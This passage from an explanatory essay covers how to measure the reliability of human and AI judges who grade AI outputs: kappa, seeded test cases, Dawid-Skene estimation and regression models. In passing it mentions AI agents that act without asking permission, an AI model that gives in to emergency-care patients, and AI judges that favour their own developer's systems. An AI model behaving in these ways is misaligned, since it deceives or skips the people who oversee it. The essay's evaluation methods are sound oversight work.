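Other clinical judges do much better. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared a judge with physicians on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant. Kappa was 0.852. In a simpler analysis of whether each response was correct, the judge's error rates in the two directions were 5.4% and 9.8%. These error rates are more useful than kappa for deciding whether to rely on the judge.

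The largest audit of AI judges discussed here, *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers or calls a tie, every judge's raw agreement with humans was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than its kappa. The paper attributes this gap to agreement by chance, which it estimates at about one third.

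Correcting for chance can't explain most of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. With raw agreement of 0.85 and chance agreement of one third, kappa would be about 0.78, but the paper reports 0.48. More likely, the gap arose because raw agreement left out every comparison that humans had called a tie, while kappa included them. If so, it mostly reflects how badly the judges handled ties, the middle option. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was about ten points, and correcting for chance accounts for nearly all of it.

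The audit also compares models' agreement with human preferences to their accuracy on questions with objectively correct answers. On MT-Bench, which uses preferences, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 had almost the same kappa (0.451 and 0.457). On JudgeBench, whose labels concern correctness, they scored 0.309 and 0.606. Someone choosing between them by agreement with human preferences would have seen little reason to prefer GPT-5.4.

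A judge's agreement with itself can be even more misleading. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, gave nearly identical verdicts when the researchers repeated a test, with a reliability of 0.992. But when they swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench comparisons and 37% of JudgeBench comparisons. (The researchers switched off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning, so the same models might do better in normal use.)

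### Seeded cases

Abou Mrad and colleagues give an invented example of 100 notes, five of them unsafe, and two judges who each agree with clinicians on 95. One judge passes all five unsafe notes. The other catches all five but wrongly fails five safe ones. Their raw agreement is the same, but only the second judge is useful for finding unsafe notes.

A team can find out which kind of reviewer it has by using seeded cases, which are packets built to have a known answer. The organiser plants a fault in a copy of a clean packet, as in a calibration session, but puts the copy into the reviewer's normal queue unmarked. The queue also needs packets known to be clean, because otherwise a reviewer who marked every packet as a fail would get a perfect score.

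Seeded cases can test holds as well. The organiser takes a packet in which one log decides the verdict, removes that log and checks that nothing else in the packet settles the question. The correct verdict on the remaining evidence is a hold, whatever the agent actually did. The results for one reviewer might look like this:

| Seeded packets | Pass | Hold | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with a plain breach | 2 | 6 | 32 |
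| 40 with no breach | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 with the deciding log removed | 9 | 10 | 1 |

The reviewer was right on 75 of 100 packets, but that total doesn't show the main problem, which is that the reviewer passed nine of the 20 packets whose deciding log was missing. The reviewer wrongly passed only 5% of plain breaches (95% interval about 1% to 17%) and wrongly failed 5% of clean packets. This reviewer needs to learn when a missing log matters, and more practice at spotting breaches wouldn't help.

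Seeded cases can also reveal a weakness that every judge shares. In a study separate from their count of errors in AI scribes' notes, Fox and colleagues tested whether AI judges could tell an intact clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, judges in eight designs did little better than chance, although they were good at spotting added or altered content. Telling the judges to check for completeness didn't fix this, but having them check each fact in the transcript against the note partly did. Reviewers of AI agents may need a similar checklist, because when an agent fails to ask for permission, the request is also missing from the record.

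Planting faults only tests for those the organiser thought of, and planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. It also can't settle what a word such as "unauthorised" means. But if two reasonable definitions of an undefined word give opposite verdicts, the organiser can include that packet as a case where the correct verdict is hold.

Seeded holds would be particularly useful for AI judges. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether an automated judge can recognise when it lacks a sufficient basis for a verdict and abstain.

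### Estimating error rates without known answers

In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating reviewers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their model assumes that each case has a true verdict that nobody can see. It also assumes that each reviewer has a fixed probability of giving each verdict for each possible truth. A program can estimate these probabilities as follows:

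1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a provisional truth.
2. Count how often each reviewer departs from the provisional truths.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible truth for each case, giving more weight to reviewers who make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

This sounds circular, but the pattern of agreement between reviewers really does contain information about their accuracy. Consider three reviewers who give only passes and fails, make independent mistakes and are each as accurate on good cases as on bad ones. For any two of them, with accuracies *p* and *q*:

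2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

Suppose the first and second reviewers agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The left side of the equation is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two figures that involve the first reviewer and dividing by the other gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so the first reviewer's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the second reviewer and 70% for the third.

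But accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so the analyst has to assume that the reviewers are right more often than wrong. If a badly worded requirement led most of a panel to the wrong verdict on most cases, the method would estimate high accuracy for the reviewers who were wrong most often.

The method also gives wrong estimates when reviewers share mistakes. Suppose the first reviewer is 90% accurate, and the other two are each 70% accurate but rely on the same misleading summary of the logs. Those two agree with each other on 90% of cases, instead of the 58% expected if their errors were independent, and each agrees with the first reviewer on 66%. The formula puts the first reviewer's accuracy at 68% and the other two at 95%. A company that weighted their verdicts by these estimates would regularly overrule its most accurate reviewer.

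*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) suggests checking whether judges' verdicts are still correlated after the model accounts for uncertainty about the truth. If they are, the analyst can use a model in which several judges respond to a common influence, or one in which particular pairs are especially likely to agree. In the simple example, three reviewers are too few for this check, because their three agreement rates are just enough to calculate their three accuracies. A fourth reviewer adds three more agreement rates but only one more accuracy to calculate. Even then, the model can treat errors that all the reviewers share as correct verdicts.

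One way to include holds is to assume that every case either meets the requirement or doesn't, and to treat a hold as a possible response. If a reviewer holds 30% of bad cases and 10% of good ones, a hold from that reviewer triples the odds that the case is bad. This method works for Tom's missing logs, because there is a fact about what the agent did, but not for an undefined word.

The other way is to treat "hold" as a possible correct verdict. The model then estimates which cases reviewers tend to hold, which may differ from the cases where the evidence is actually insufficient. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) shows how a panel can lose a middle category. Three AI judges classified 95 simulated emergency-care conversations by whether an AI model gave in to the patient, and their majority verdict on that question matched two clinicians almost perfectly (kappas of 0.957 and 0.936). Gemini 2.5 Flash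 labeled 7.4% of the conversations "avoidance", which was within the clinicians' range. The other two judges never used that label, so it never appeared in the majority verdict. A Dawid-Skene program that started from those majorities would at first treat all of Gemini's "avoidance" labels as mistakes.

### Separating reviewers, items and systems

A reviewer who fails many transcripts may be strict, or may have received the worst transcripts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has proposed regression models that can separate these explanations. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes how a single model can estimate both how well an AI system performs and how its graders behave. For passes and fails, the equation could be:

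log-odds of a pass = baseline + system + item + reviewer + (reviewer × system)

Log-odds express probabilities on a scale where effects can be added. A value of 0 means 50%, and a value of 1 means about 73%. Suppose an average reviewer's log-odds of passing a typical transcript from one system are 1. A strict reviewer with an effect of −1 passes it 50% of the time. An AI judge that favours systems from its own developer might have a general leniency of 0 but an extra effect of +0.7 for this system, so it passes the transcript about 85% of the time. The last term in the equation separates that favouritism from general leniency.

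AISI uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect. This is useful when a team has few reviewers. *Skewed Score* (2025), the paper that presents the method in full, uses only simulated data in its examples, so it shows what the models can estimate but gives no evidence about how biased any real judge is.

The reviewers' assignments have to overlap. If one reviewer judges only the old model and another only the new one, a regression can't separate a worse model from a stricter reviewer. The order of the items may also affect the verdicts. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) models an AI judge that rates a shuffled batch, with separate terms for the effect of earlier items, unusual behaviour at the start of a batch and differences between whole batches. It takes the judge's criterion as given, so its method can correct for the order of the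 items but not for a bad criterion.

A related method helps a team decide whether to pay for more reviewers or more test items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, splits the variation in scores into parts due to models, items, reviewers and their combinations. When every reviewer judges every item, the error variance in a comparison of models is:

(model × reviewer variance) / reviewers + (model × item variance) / items + (remaining variance) / (reviewers × items)

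With invented variances of 0.12, 2 and 3, three reviewers and 200 items give an error variance of 0.055. Doubling the items lowers it to 0.048, while doubling the reviewers lowers it to 0.033. Both changes double the number of verdicts, but adding reviewers helps more here because reviewers differ in how they treat particular models.

Neither approach can detect an error that all reviewers make equally. If everyone is too lenient by the same amount, the reviewers don't vary, and the leniency becomes part of the baseline. Correcting it requires some cases with outside scores. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) fits a line between an AI judge's scores and human scores for the same cases:

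corrected score = α + β × judge's score

If α is −1 and β is 1, the judge scores everything one point higher than the human reviewers, so the correction turns a 7 into a 6. The correction moves the judge's scores towards the human scores, including any mistakes in them. It also gives a 95% interval for each corrected score, which could be a basis for holds. If the pass mark is 6 and the interval runs from 5 to 7, the judge's score isn't enough to decide the case.

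A regression can also use "held or decided" as its outcome, which estimates each reviewer's tendency to hold without assuming that a hold lies midway between a pass and a fail. If Tom holds 30% of the packets and Ruth holds 5% of the same packets, the model can estimate how much of that difference reflects a lasting habit and how much could be chance. It can't determine which of them holds the right number of packets, because that depends partly on how harmful it is to delay a decision.
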